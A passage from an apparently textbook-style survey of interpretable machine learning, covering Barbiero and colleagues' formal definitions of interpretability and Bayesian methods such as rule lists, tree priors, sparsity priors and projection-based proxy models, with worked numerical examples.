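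Their example is a model that classifies pictures of the digits 0 and 1. Its inputs X₁ and X₂ translate into "is a one" and "is red", and its output Y translates into "is even". For a black 0, the inputs are (0, 0) and the output is 1. A person can reach an answer in words by two routes. They can run the model and translate its output, which gives "even", or they can translate the inputs into "not a one, not red" and predict the answer themselves, which also gives "even". Inference equivariance holds if the two routes agree for every input.

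A largely overlapping team had introduced this test in August 2025, in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. Barbiero and colleagues represented the user by a single function, h, and in their example the user decides from their own knowledge whether the digit is even. That is close to Pan and Zhang's approach. *Position*, published the following January, replaced h with a set of mental models and required only that one of them reproduce the model's outputs.

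In the 2025 version, interpretability is also a matter of degree. A model is partly interpretable if the two routes agree for only some inputs, much as in Pan and Zhang's use of u. Interpretability also depends on the user. Barbiero and colleagues wrote that in principle any function is interpretable, because some translation and some user could always make the routes agree. The definition therefore rules out no function until a researcher specifies the user.

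### Why one condition is not enough

A person might predict every output of a model correctly and still misunderstand what its parts mean. *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, by Barbiero and colleagues, gives the example of a model with variables labelled "nulla" (none) and "unum" (one) that uses them the wrong way round. If a person translates "nulla" as "one" and "unum" as "zero", their predictions match the model's outputs on every picture. But anyone who took the labels at face value would believe the opposite of what the variables represent.

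To specify when a translation is acceptable, they define a concept as a set of words paired with a set of objects. The objects must be exactly those that all the words describe, and the words must be exactly those that describe all the objects. Suppose the available words are "red", "zero" and "even", and the objects are a red 1, a red 0, a black 0 and a red apple. "Red" describes the red 1, the red 0 and the apple, and no other word describes all three, so this pair is a concept. "Red" and "zero" together describe only the red 0, but 0 is also even, so "even" must be added to the words to make this pair a concept. A translation is sound if it preserves these pairings. Replacing "black" with the French "noir" is sound because both words describe the same objects, but replacing it with "un" (one) is not.

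Barbiero and colleagues use this condition to rule out trees that test individual pixels, even if they have few leaves. They see sparsity as a consequence of more basic requirements. A model that discards unnecessary information will often have few inputs, and someone who can handle only short formulas needs a short one.

The fourth condition adds what the person can do with the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate it with a model of "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives a high probability when exactly one of two conditions is true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the model first computes a score:

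α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β

It then converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With α = 4 and β = −2, the score is −2 if neither or both conditions are true, which gives a probability of 0.12, and 2 if exactly one is true, which gives 0.88.

Now suppose that a student can reason only with scores of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. With both weights at 4 and b at −2, the student gets three of the four cases right:

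| x₁ | x₂ | Model's score | Student's score | Researcher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 6 | −2 |

In the last case the student predicts a probability of 0.998, but the model gives 0.12. No other weights can correct all four cases at once. For any score of the student's type, the values in the first and last rows add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the values in the two middle rows. In the model the two totals are −4 and 4.

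The researcher can also use a term that stays at zero until both conditions are true:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃ max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + b

Setting a₁ = a₂ = 4, a₃ = −8 and b = −2 reproduces the model exactly. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. If interpretability is a matter of degree, the model is interpretable to the student in three cases out of four.

The example shows how the definition depends on the user, but its student is artificial. A real student could easily memorise the four probabilities and predict the model perfectly without any formula. Barbiero and colleagues take the set of mental models as given, but when a model has only two yes-or-no inputs, it is hard to justify assuming that a person can't use a four-row table. The restriction is more realistic when there are too many cases to memorise.

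### From four conditions to three premises

In June 2026 the team published a revised theory in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. Here Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability for a "bounded formal user". This user has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. They propose three premises for such a user:

1. The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
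2. The model's output depends only on those concepts. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture must not change the answer.
3. The model combines the concepts in a way the user can manage. A rule with a thousand conditions may be perfectly clear in each part, but nobody can use it.

The first and third premises restate the January conditions about concepts and about the family of models, and the second plays a role similar to information invariance. There is no longer a separate condition about predicting the output, and Barbiero and colleagues regard the ability to simulate a model as part of the third premise.

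They also changed what it means for a user and a model to agree on a concept. If a user rates one apple 0.9 for roundness and another 0.3, the model must put the apples in the same order, but its scores can differ. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for size, it must also raise the model's, though not necessarily by the same amount, just as the numbers would differ if one measured in inches and the other in centimetres. This is a sensible way to define shared meaning, but it makes the model's output harder to predict. A user who puts their own scores into the model's formula may get a different output, so to predict the exact result they also need to see the model's scores.

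Each premise leads to a quantity a computer can measure. For the second premise, Barbiero and colleagues compare the directions in which the output and the concepts change. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the only concept is z₁. The violation score is 0 for an output equal to z₁, which changes only when the concept does, and 1 for an output equal to z₂. The score is 0.5 for an output of z₁ + z₂, because it depends equally on the concept and on a number outside the user's vocabulary.

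For the third premise, they describe a family of models by a transformation that leaves its members unchanged. For instance, a linear function's value at any point equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side. The function c² fails this test, because it equals 9 at c = 3 but its values at 2 and 4 average 10. An insurer's roughness penalty also compares neighbouring points, but it only discourages curvature, while this premise forbids it for a user who can follow only straight lines. A linear model with a thousand concepts still passes the test, so a designer who wants a small model must add further requirements, for example that certain concepts have no effect.

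Barbiero and colleagues used the first premise to test three existing models that process images and text. They made copies of one handwritten digit with more and more red and compared the models' rankings with the true order. All three made many errors. Two of the models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes gave a different answer when the same two pictures were swapped. The team then sorted a series of reference images by redness and matched each test picture to the nearest one, using Moondream2's internal representation. This gave the correct order for every pair. The model evidently encoded the amount of red, but its answers did not use the word "red" consistently.

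A designer can penalize violations of the three premises during training, or build the premises into the model's structure so that they always hold. Barbiero and colleagues claim, based partly on experiments with language models, that a model can satisfy their symmetries without losing accuracy.

### Too many inputs to check

To be certain that a person can predict a model, someone would have to compare the two on every possible input. Barbiero and colleagues raise this objection themselves. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. At a billion checks per second, that would take about 40 trillion years. (Both *Foundations of Interpretable Models* and *Position* put the number above that of atoms in the observable universe. The usual estimate is about 10⁸⁰ atoms, which an image of 17 by 17 pixels would exceed.)

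They respond by checking the concepts instead of the pixels. If the output depends on five yes-or-no concepts, there are 32 combinations to check, and each check covers every image with that combination. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues prove that the number of checks falls below the exponential figure if and only if a smaller set of variables preserves all the information relevant to the task and the translation into the person's terms is sound.

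This reduces the work considerably, but the step from pixels to concepts is still hard to check. The 32 checks show that a person can predict the answer from concepts such as "round" and "red", but researchers can test only on examples whether the model will recognise roundness correctly in a new photograph. The number of combinations also grows quickly, passing a million with 20 concepts. A person can then predict the answers only if the model has a simple structure. For a linear model with 20 concepts, a person needs to learn only 21 numbers to work out any of the million answers.

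### The person's own model is unknown

Pan and Zhang's reasons for not writing down human reasoning also apply to a set of mental models. Nobody can list all the functions that a particular doctor can follow. Barbiero and colleagues therefore make the description of the user an explicit assumption. If a hospital decides that its doctors can follow linear models with up to five concepts, a researcher can prove whether a given model qualifies.

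In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues conclude that formal properties of this kind need no user study, because mathematics or measurement can establish whether a model satisfies the chosen premises. User studies should address the choices that depend on users, such as which premises to adopt and how to present the model. They add that a study could also disprove the claim that a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

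This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the user study more important than it may appear. If a model meets all three premises and the hospital's doctors still cannot predict it, the proof does not apply to them, even though it holds for the formal user. Pan and Zhang's method at least has a real person examine each neuron, but recognising part of a model is much easier than predicting the whole model.

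### Whether a universal definition is possible

Murphy (2023) holds in *Probabilistic Machine Learning* that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability is possible. Barbiero and colleagues link this view to the observation that interpretability depends on the user and the task. The XOR example seems to support Murphy, since the same formula is interpretable to one person and not to another.

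In *Position*, Barbiero and colleagues reply that a definition can be universal and still refer to a particular user. Three of their four conditions mention a user. Similarly, whether a shelf is reachable depends on the person, but the definition of "reachable" is the same for everyone. Barbiero and colleagues also argue that the lack of a formal basis has left the field with long, inconsistent lists of desirable properties, many of which they can derive from a few principles.

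That reply answers the claim that interpretability can't have a general definition because it depends on the user. It does less to settle disagreements in practice, which are mostly about what a given user can follow. We can measure someone's reach with a tape measure, but we have no comparable procedure for finding a person's set of mental models. Murphy could accept the four conditions as a useful template and still deny that they define interpretability until someone explains how to fill in the description of the user.

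The team's position has also shifted. In August 2025 they called their definition "not universal", but in January 2026 they defended mathematical universality. In January they also considered the objection that symmetries might not capture every aspect of interpretability, given that researchers disagree even about what "simple" means. They answered that others could add or refine conditions as needed. By June they were presenting the theory as a template for constructing many theories, and they compared changing its premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different geometry. The June paper lists as an open question whether its three premises are complete.

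## The case for putting the preference in the prior

A Bayesian modeller who has chosen a measure of size can use it in the prior to give small models a higher starting probability than large ones. The data then raise or lower each model's probability. Cynthia Rudin, Benjamin Letham, Tong Wang and their co-authors developed this approach for rule lists and similar models. Its main advantage is that there is only one model, so doctors can read the same rules that produce the forecasts.

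The approach also keeps the usual Bayesian treatment of uncertainty. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, give a small example, a rule list for passengers on the Titanic:

- An adult man had a 21% chance of survival (19% to 23%).
- Otherwise, a third-class passenger had a 44% chance (38% to 51%).
- Otherwise, a first-class passenger had a 96% chance (92% to 99%).
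- Anyone else had an 88% chance (82% to 94%).

The ranges are 95% credible intervals, so each group's true rate lies inside its range with 95% posterior probability. The ranges show that the figure for third class is less certain than the one for adult men.

Users can also set such a prior without much statistical training, because its settings are the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule that they expect. Letham and colleagues expect few of both, since they work under the hypothesis that many real data sets allow accurate models that are surprisingly small. If that is true, a prior that favours short lists reflects a reasonable belief about the data as well as making the model easier to read.

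### How Bayesian rule lists work

The method of Letham and colleagues has four steps.

1. **Collect candidate conditions.** An algorithm searches the data for every condition, such as "diabetes" or "diabetes and heart disease", that applies to enough cases and has few enough parts. Only these candidates can appear in a list.
2. **Set the prior.** The number of rules, m, follows a Poisson distribution with rate λ, so its probability is proportional to λ^m/m!. The number of conditions in each rule follows another Poisson distribution with rate η. The prior then treats all candidates with that number of conditions as equally likely.
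3. **Calculate the likelihood.** Each case belongs to the first rule that applies to it. Every rule has its own unknown risk with a flat prior, and the method averages over all its possible values.
4. **Sample lists from the posterior.** Starting from a random list, the algorithm repeatedly proposes to move, add or remove one rule, and accepts or rejects the change at random. The chance of acceptance depends on how probable the new list is compared with the old one. Over a long run, the algorithm visits each list in proportion to its posterior probability.

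The ten patients from the earlier example show how the third step works. Seven recovered and three did not. If one risk applies to all ten, the probability of these outcomes, in the order in which they occurred, is 7! × 3!/11!, or 1/1,320. Adding a rule that separates the three who did not recover from the seven who did raises the probability to 1/8 × 1/4, or 1/32, about 41 times as high. The longer list has the higher posterior probability unless the prior makes the shorter one more than about 41 times as probable.

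Sampling produces thousands of lists but a doctor needs one, so Letham and colleagues choose the most probable list among those of about average length, with about the average number of conditions per rule. They don't use the most probable list overall because it can be much shorter than is typical of the posterior. There are far more long lists than short ones, so each long list gets only a small share of the prior probability. The alternative is to average the forecasts of all the sampled lists, but they accept that nobody can read the result as a single model.

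### Predicting strokes

Letham and colleagues tested the method on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Doctors often estimate stroke risk with a score called CHADS₂, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or a similar event. A later version, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, adds three risk factors.

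The data came from claims to Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Letham and colleagues selected all 12,586 patients whose records covered the year before and the year after their diagnosis. Of these, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year. The possible inputs were age, gender and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions. The team divided the patients into five groups and tested the model on each group after fitting it to the other four. They allowed at most two conditions per rule, which left about 2,200 candidates.

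They set λ to 3 and η to 1 to get a list about as complex as CHADS₂. That is a choice made for the reader's benefit, and Afrabandpey and colleagues object that a prior should express beliefs about the data, not preferences about the model. One of the five resulting lists was:

| First line that applies to the patient | Risk of stroke within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
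| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

The risk of 4.6% applies only to people aged 70 or under who have none of the conditions above that line. The risks do not fall steadily from top to bottom. A follow-up method, Falling Rule Lists, uses a similar prior but requires each risk to be no higher than the one before, so the patients at greatest risk always come first.

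Letham and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke than for one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Average over all sampled rule lists | 0.775 |
| Random forest (an ensemble of trees) | 0.774 |
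| Sparse logistic regression | 0.767 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 |
| Support vector machine (an opaque classifier) | 0.753 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 |
| Decision trees (CART and C5.0) | 0.704 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.677 |

The single list was clearly better than both medical scores, although the comparison favours it. The team trained the lists on patients from the same database as the test patients, while the original study of CHADS₂ used 1,733 patients from a different programme. The list scored 0.018 lower than the random forest. The ranking was similar when the team analysed women and men separately, but the gap between the list and the forest grew to 0.035 for the 4,218 men.

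The top line of the table weakens the claim that this approach handles uncertainty in the usual way. Full Bayesian averaging matched the random forest, but only by combining many lists. The single list's AUC is 0.019 lower because it leaves out the uncertainty about which list is right. Its credible intervals leave this out too. The first rule's interval, 53.8% to 63.8%, covers uncertainty about the risk in that group, but not about whether the group belongs in the list. Letham and colleagues found that the five lists shared many conditions, yet they recommend the full average to anyone who needs forecasts that stay stable when the data change slightly.

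Finding a good list took about 21 minutes per group of patients on the hardware of the time. *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2017) made the search about a hundred times faster than previous work, while still using the posterior from the 2015 model as the objective.

### Rule sets

The rules in a rule set have no order. The set predicts "yes" for any case that satisfies at least one rule, and "no" for all others. *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) includes a rule set that predicts who will accept a coupon for a coffee house. It predicts "yes" for people who go to coffee houses at least once a month, and who either have no urgent destination and no children in the car, or have a full day before the coupon expires.

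Wang and colleagues offer two priors. One uses Poisson distributions for the number of rules and their lengths, much as in a rule list. The other groups candidate rules by length and gives each length its own probability of selection, so a user can make rules with three conditions rarer than rules with one. The likelihood's two parameters are the probability that a "yes" is correct and the probability that a "no" is correct.

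The prior also makes the search easier. If each added rule lowers a model's prior probability, a rule that covers very few cases can't improve the fit enough to make up for this, and the algorithm can discard it without checking further. On a data set of finished games of noughts and crosses, Wang and colleagues began with 84,429 candidate rules. Their bounds reduced these to 9.0% of that number, and a stronger prior reduced them to 4.7%. The method then found the eight winning lines and classified every game correctly.

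Those games suit a rule set perfectly, since eight short rules determine the winner. On ten public data sets, with at most three conditions per rule, the average accuracy rank was 2.6 for both versions of the method, 2.7 for random forests and 2.8 for support vector machines. The best of the simpler methods, the tree algorithm C4.5, had an average rank of 4.3.

### Priors on decision trees

Chipman, George and McCulloch (1997), in *A Bayesian approach to CART*, proposed priors that give more probability to trees with fewer nodes. A version from 1998 is still in use. *StochTree* (2025), a software package for R and Python, presents it as a process that grows a tree at random. The tree begins as a single leaf. At each leaf, the process either stops or splits the leaf in two, choosing the input and the cut-off at random. Sullivan, Tiwari and Thrun (2023), in *MAPTree*, give the probability of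 a split as

p_split(d) = α(1 + d)^(−β)

where d is the number of questions above the leaf. The usual settings are α = 0.95 and β = 2. The first leaf then splits with probability 0.95, a leaf below one question with probability 0.24, and a leaf below two questions with probability 0.11. Multiplying these along the branches gives a probability of 0.05 for a tree with one leaf, 0.55 for two leaves and 0.28 for three. Only about 3% of trees have five leaves or more.

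This prior depends on a tree's shape as well as its size. A four-leaf tree in which every patient answers two questions is more than twice as probable as any particular four-leaf chain, in which some patients answer three. *Bayesian CART* (Wu, Tjelmeland and West, 2007) proposed a "pinball prior" that lets the modeller set the distributions of size and shape explicitly.

A prior on small trees does not guarantee a readable model. BART uses the same prior, but nobody can follow the sum of its trees. The prior also does not have to determine the final choice of tree. In *Bayesian CART Model Search* (1998), the prior guides the search towards promising trees, and the modeller can then choose one by posterior probability or by another criterion, such as the misclassification rate.

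Sampling from the posterior over trees is slow, and the algorithms often get stuck near one tree. Sullivan and colleagues instead search directly for the most probable tree and can prove when they have found it. On 16 real data sets, their trees were either more accurate than those of competing methods or about as accurate and much smaller. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025) also uses a Bayesian posterior over trees and treats the prior on tree structure as a design choice.

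Jakaite and Schetinin (2026), in *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees*, study a prior that favours small trees more strongly than the 1998 prior does. The probability of k leaves is proportional to e^(−γ(k−1)) divided by the number of possible tree shapes with k leaves. With γ = 1, the average tree has 1.4 leaves, compared with 2.5 under the 1998 prior. When the correct tree has a single leaf, meaning that no input helps, they calculate that 74 records are enough to guarantee a risk within 0.05 of the best under their prior, compared with 599 under the 1998 prior.

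The new prior's strong preference for small trees saves data only when the correct tree is very small. The number of records required is −ln(prior probability of the correct size) divided by 2 × 0.05². If the correct tree has three leaves, the new prior gives that size a probability of 0.047 and the older prior gives it 0.275, so the new prior requires about 610 records and the older one about 260.

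### Sparsity priors for regression

A sparsity prior for a linear model attaches an indicator z to each input, equal to 1 if the model uses the input and 0 if not:

forecast = z₁β₁x₁ + z₂β₂x₂ + … + z_pβ_px_p

If each indicator is 1 with a prior probability of 0.1, a model with 50 possible inputs will use five on average. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) applies this idea to planning experiments that identify which of many factors affect an outcome. Its algorithm, based on a method George and McCulloch published in 1993, alternates between drawing the coefficients for a given set of indicators and updating the indicators given the data. The share of draws in which a factor's indicator is 1 estimates the probability that the factor matters, and the method keeps factors for which this probability exceeds 0.5.

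The cut-off turns a posterior over many models into one short list of inputs, but it can mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose two blood tests measure nearly the same thing, and the model needs one of them but not both. The posterior may give each test a 0.48 probability of being in the model. A cut-off of 0.5 would drop both, even though the model almost certainly needs one.

Some sparsity priors have no indicators. The lasso, the method behind the sparse logistic regression in the stroke study, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This is equivalent to a prior on each coefficient with a sharp peak at zero. With this prior, the most probable set of coefficients given the data often includes exact zeros, so choosing that set gives a sparse model. Averaging over the posterior instead would almost always give every input a nonzero coefficient.

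### Why a prior and a penalty are equivalent

All these priors work in the same way as the complexity penalties that non-Bayesian researchers use. Taking logarithms in Bayes' theorem gives, for a model f and data y,

log p(f | y) = log p(y | f) + log p(f) − log p(y)

The last term is the same for every model. The most probable model is therefore the one that minimises

−log p(y | f) − log p(f)

The first part measures how badly the model fits, and the second is a penalty that grows as the model's prior probability falls. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2015) use this sum as the objective of their search in *Or's of And's for Interpretable Classification, with Application to Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, an earlier version of the work on rule sets. Sullivan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for trees by defining a score that is lowest for the most probable tree.

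It also works in reverse. Given any penalty Ω(f), a modeller can define a prior proportional to e^(−Ω(f)), as long as these values have a finite sum, which they always do for a finite set of models. Every measure of size therefore implies a prior:

| Penalty | Equivalent prior |
|---|---|
| A constant c for each leaf | Each extra leaf multiplies a tree's prior probability by e^(−c) |
| ln 9, or 2.2, for each input | Each input has a prior probability of 0.1 of being in the model |
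| A multiple of the sum of absolute coefficients | A sharp peak at zero for each coefficient |
| Nothing up to a depth of four, infinite beyond it | Zero probability for any deeper tree |

The penalty doesn't have to be a count. Lage and colleagues, for instance, based a prior on measurements of how people use different models.

The general search formula that Laub and colleagues adapted adds C times a penalty to the average error. If that error is the average log score with its sign reversed, multiplying the whole formula by the number of records, n, recovers the Bayesian sum, and the penalty becomes nC per leaf. With C = 0.01, each leaf adds 10 to the total when there are 1,000 records and 100 when there are 10,000. Keeping C constant is therefore equivalent to using a stricter prior for larger data sets. A true prior does not depend on the number of records, so the corresponding C has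 to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

### Soft priors fade with data, but hard limits do not

A soft prior makes large models improbable without ruling them out. Take the Poisson prior from the stroke study, with a rate of 3. A list with three rules has a weight of 3³/3!, and a list with seven has a weight of 3⁷/7!. The ratio is 840/81, so the longer list begins with a disadvantage of ln(840/81), or about 2.3 nats. (A nat is one unit on the scale of natural logarithms.)

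Now suppose that the four extra rules improve the log score by only 0.001 nats per record. This is like raising the probability of the correct outcome from 0.8000 to 0.8008. Over 10,000 records, about the number used to fit each list in the stroke study, the improvement adds up to 10 nats. This outweighs the 2.3 nats from the prior and makes seven rules about 2,100 times as probable as three.

The full prior penalizes longer lists more than this, because each extra condition also has to be drawn from the candidates. If 100 of the candidates in the stroke study were single conditions, each extra rule of that kind would lower the log prior by another 5 nats, and four would lower it by 20. The longer list would then need about 22,000 records to match the shorter one's posterior probability, instead of 2,300. But the penalty is still fixed, while the gain from a better fit grows with every record.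 The stroke lists had six rules and a final "everyone else" case, although the prior mean was three rules.

A user could try to keep the list short by choosing a lower rate. Counting only the length term, a rate of 0.44 would cancel the gain of 10 nats. With 100,000 records, the gain would be 100 nats, and cancelling it would take a rate below one in ten billion, which nobody believes about rule lists before seeing any data.

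Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that "it is possible for the prior to be overwhelmed with data". They proved an upper limit on the number of rules in the most probable rule set, but this limit rises as records accumulate. A simulation by Jakaite and Schetinin shows the same effect for trees. The correct tree had three leaves, and they recorded the average posterior probability of that size under each prior:

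| Records | Prior with γ = 1 | 1998 prior |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.133 | 0.284 |
| 80 | 0.603 | 0.690 |
| 300 | 0.959 | 0.906 |
| 800 | 0.977 | 0.948 |

Before any data, the older prior makes the correct size about six times as probable as the new one does. After 800 records, the two priors give almost the same result. A Bayesian should want this from a prior that expresses a belief, since evidence ought to correct a mistaken belief. It is less useful to a hospital whose doctors can remember only seven rules, because that limit stays the same however many records the hospital collects.

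Only a hard limit, which gives zero probability to every larger model, guarantees a small model regardless of the data. Most of the methods above combine a hard limit with a soft prior. The stroke study limited each rule to two conditions and excluded any condition that applied to too few patients, however well it predicted strokes.

More data cannot restore the accuracy lost to such a limit. Wang and colleagues generated data from 20 rules, then searched for a rule set among 5,000 candidate rules with at most seven conditions each. The sets they found had 12 rules on average and were slightly less accurate than the true rules. Accuracy fell as the number of inputs rose, and adding records did not restore it. Among their real data sets, the largest loss was on positions from the game Connect Four. Rule sets with at most three conditions per rule classified 76% of the positions correctly,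 compared with 83% for C4.5 and 86% for a random forest.

Choosing the limit is also difficult. Sullivan and colleagues report that the most accurate tree of a given depth often overfits if too much depth is allowed. Searches that instead penalise size often produce trees too simple to fit the data well.

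## The case for a separate utility function

Afrabandpey and colleagues object to priors chosen to make a model easier to read, such as the one in the stroke study. They propose expressing the preference for simple models in a utility function, which scores how desirable each model is, and using the prior only to describe beliefs about the data.

In this method, the modeller first fits the most accurate Bayesian model available, called the reference model, regardless of whether anyone can follow it. The modeller then chooses a simple stand-in, called the proxy model, using a score called the interpretability utility. This score measures agreement with the reference model, minus a penalty for complexity.

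### Beliefs and preferences

Decision theory separates beliefs from preferences. A decision-maker estimates how probable each outcome is, decides how good each action would be under each outcome, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Someone who hates getting wet may carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is only 20%, but that dislike is no reason to raise the forecast to 60%.

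An interpretability prior changes the forecast. Suppose a modeller thinks a three-leaf tree and a ten-leaf tree are equally plausible, and the data then favour the larger one by 20 to 1. For one patient, the larger tree gives a 0.9 chance of recovery and the smaller tree gives 0.5. The average, weighted by posterior probability, is 0.88. If the modeller instead makes the smaller tree 100 times as probable in the prior because doctors find it easier to read, the forecast drops to 0.57, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

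The problem gets worse with more than one reader. A doctor on a ward may want a tree with three leaves, while a researcher can cope with thirty. Interpretability priors would require a separate prior for each of them, and therefore two posteriors, which could give different forecasts for the same patient. With a utility function, both trees approximate the forecasts of a single posterior.

A penalty in the utility function also keeps its influence as data accumulate, whereas a soft prior loses it. Afrabandpey and colleagues weigh the penalty against the average loss per case, so an extra leaf has to reduce that average by the same amount whether there are a hundred cases or a million.

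The argument is weaker when the modeller expects a small model to be correct, as Letham and colleagues often do. Since every penalty corresponds to some prior, the two approaches can pick the same model. They still differ in the forecasts the modeller reports and in whether the small model has to fit the data or the reference model.

### Projection methods for linear models

The idea of matching a small model's forecasts to a large one's is much older than this argument. In 1968 Dennis Lindley considered a regression in which some inputs might be missing, or too costly to measure, when a forecast was needed. *Advances in projection predictive inference* (McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea from Lindley through Goutis and Robert (1998) and Dupuis and Robert (2003). Statisticians call these projection methods because they map the posterior of a large model onto a smaller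 one.

Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, wrote the preference for few inputs into a loss function, which is a utility with the sign reversed:

λ × (number of inputs used) + (average squared error of the forecasts)

The errors concern future outcomes, so the expected loss averages them over the posterior predictive distribution. Most of the terms are the same for every candidate model and don't affect the comparison. Apart from the penalty, the only remaining term is the squared distance between the candidate's forecasts and the full model's mean forecasts. To minimise expected loss, the small model has to fit those mean forecasts.

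This approach works with any prior. Hahn and Carvalho fitted three models with different priors to a data set on crime in the United States, with 47 observations and 15 possible inputs. They then kept the smallest model whose forecasts were not clearly worse than the full model's. All three priors led to the same seven inputs. Keeping each input with a posterior probability above 0.5 gave less stable results, with seven inputs under one prior and eleven under another. Four of the eleven had probabilities of only 0.51 or 0.52.

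Projection also handles overlapping inputs. The crime data include police spending in two successive years. *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization* (Woody, Carvalho and Murray, 2019) reports that in the full model, the posterior for each year's coefficient had one peak near zero and another away from it, because the model could drop either input if it kept the other. Once the smaller model dropped one, the posterior for the other's coefficient no longer had a peak near zero.

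*Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems* (Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari, 2018) simulates data in which half of the 50 inputs are relevant and strongly correlated with one another. A sparsity prior followed by the 0.5 cut-off found no relevant input in about half of the data sets. In one example, the paper's own method also uses a sparsity prior in the reference model, then selects the inputs to keep by projection.

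Choosing λ, or the model's size, still requires judgement. Woody and colleagues recommend six inputs for the crime data, where Hahn and Carvalho reported seven. With six, the small model reproduces about 95% of the variation in the full model's forecasts, and its prediction intervals are about 5% wider.

### Fitting the proxy model

*Decision making and uncertainty quantification for individualized treatments* (2017) fitted a single tree to the treatment effects that BART had estimated for each patient, a strategy it called "fit-the-fit". *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback-Leibler Projections* (2018) used the KL divergence to fit a sparse linear model to a Bayesian model's predictions near one case. Afrabandpey and colleagues combined the two approaches in a general method that works with any family of simple models and any Bayesian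 reference model.

Let M be the reference model, with parameters θ drawn from its posterior, and let η describe the proxy, including its splits and leaf values. The proxy minimises

average over cases of KL(p(y | x, θ, M) ‖ p(y | x, η)) + Ω(η)

where Ω is the complexity penalty, for example a constant α times the number of leaves. The KL divergence equals the reference model's expected log score minus the proxy's. The first of these does not depend on the proxy, so minimising the whole expression is equivalent to maximising

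average over cases of E[log p(y | x, η)] − Ω(η)

The expectation treats outcomes as if the reference model generated them. This last expression is the interpretability utility.

For a forecast of a quantity, the formula becomes simple. Suppose that for case i the reference model forecasts a normal distribution with mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ. The tree puts the case in a leaf with value μ and uses one variance, s², for all its leaves. The expected log score for that case is

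−½ log(2πs²) − [vᵢ + (mᵢ − μ)²] / (2s²)

The best value for a leaf is therefore the average of the reference means in it. The best s² is the average of vᵢ + (mᵢ − μ)² over all cases, so the tree's uncertainty is larger when it matches the reference model badly. With these values, maximising the score means minimising log s², and the final criterion is log s² + α × (number of leaves).

Trying every possible tree would take too long, so Afrabandpey and colleagues build one in two stages:

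1. **Grow.** Starting from a single leaf, the algorithm tries every input and cut-off, makes the split that most improves the fit, and repeats this within each new leaf. It stops when the leaves reach a minimum size.
2. **Prune.** The algorithm then removes splits one at a time, beginning with the one that contributes least to the fit for each leaf it adds. This gives a series of ever smaller trees, each of them best for some range of α.

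They choose among these trees by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a fifth of the data and checks how well each tree predicts it. This is hard to reconcile with their own argument. If α expresses how much accuracy a reader would give up for a smaller tree, only the reader can supply it, but cross-validation picks the tree that predicts best without considering how easy it is to understand.

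### A worked example

Suppose the reference model forecasts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 at six inputs. With the variance s² fixed, the criterion reduces to the squared mismatch plus a penalty of α for each leaf. The best two-leaf tree puts the first three inputs in one leaf and the last three in the other, with leaf values of 2 and 5. The squared mismatch is 1 + 0 + 1 in each leaf, or 4 in total. The table gives the best tree of each size.

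| Leaves | Squared mismatch | Cost at α = 1 | Cost at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | **10** |
| 3 | 1.5 | **4.5** | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 |

Three leaves give the lowest objective value at α = 1 (4.5), and two leaves give the lowest at α = 3 (10). The third leaf reduces the mismatch by 2.5, so it is worth adding only if α is below 2.5.

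The grow-and-prune method does not always find the best tree. Here it splits in the middle first, because that reduces the mismatch most. The best three-leaf tree has a pair in each leaf and no split in the middle, so the algorithm can no longer reach it. At α = 1 it produces a tree with four leaves and an objective value of 5.

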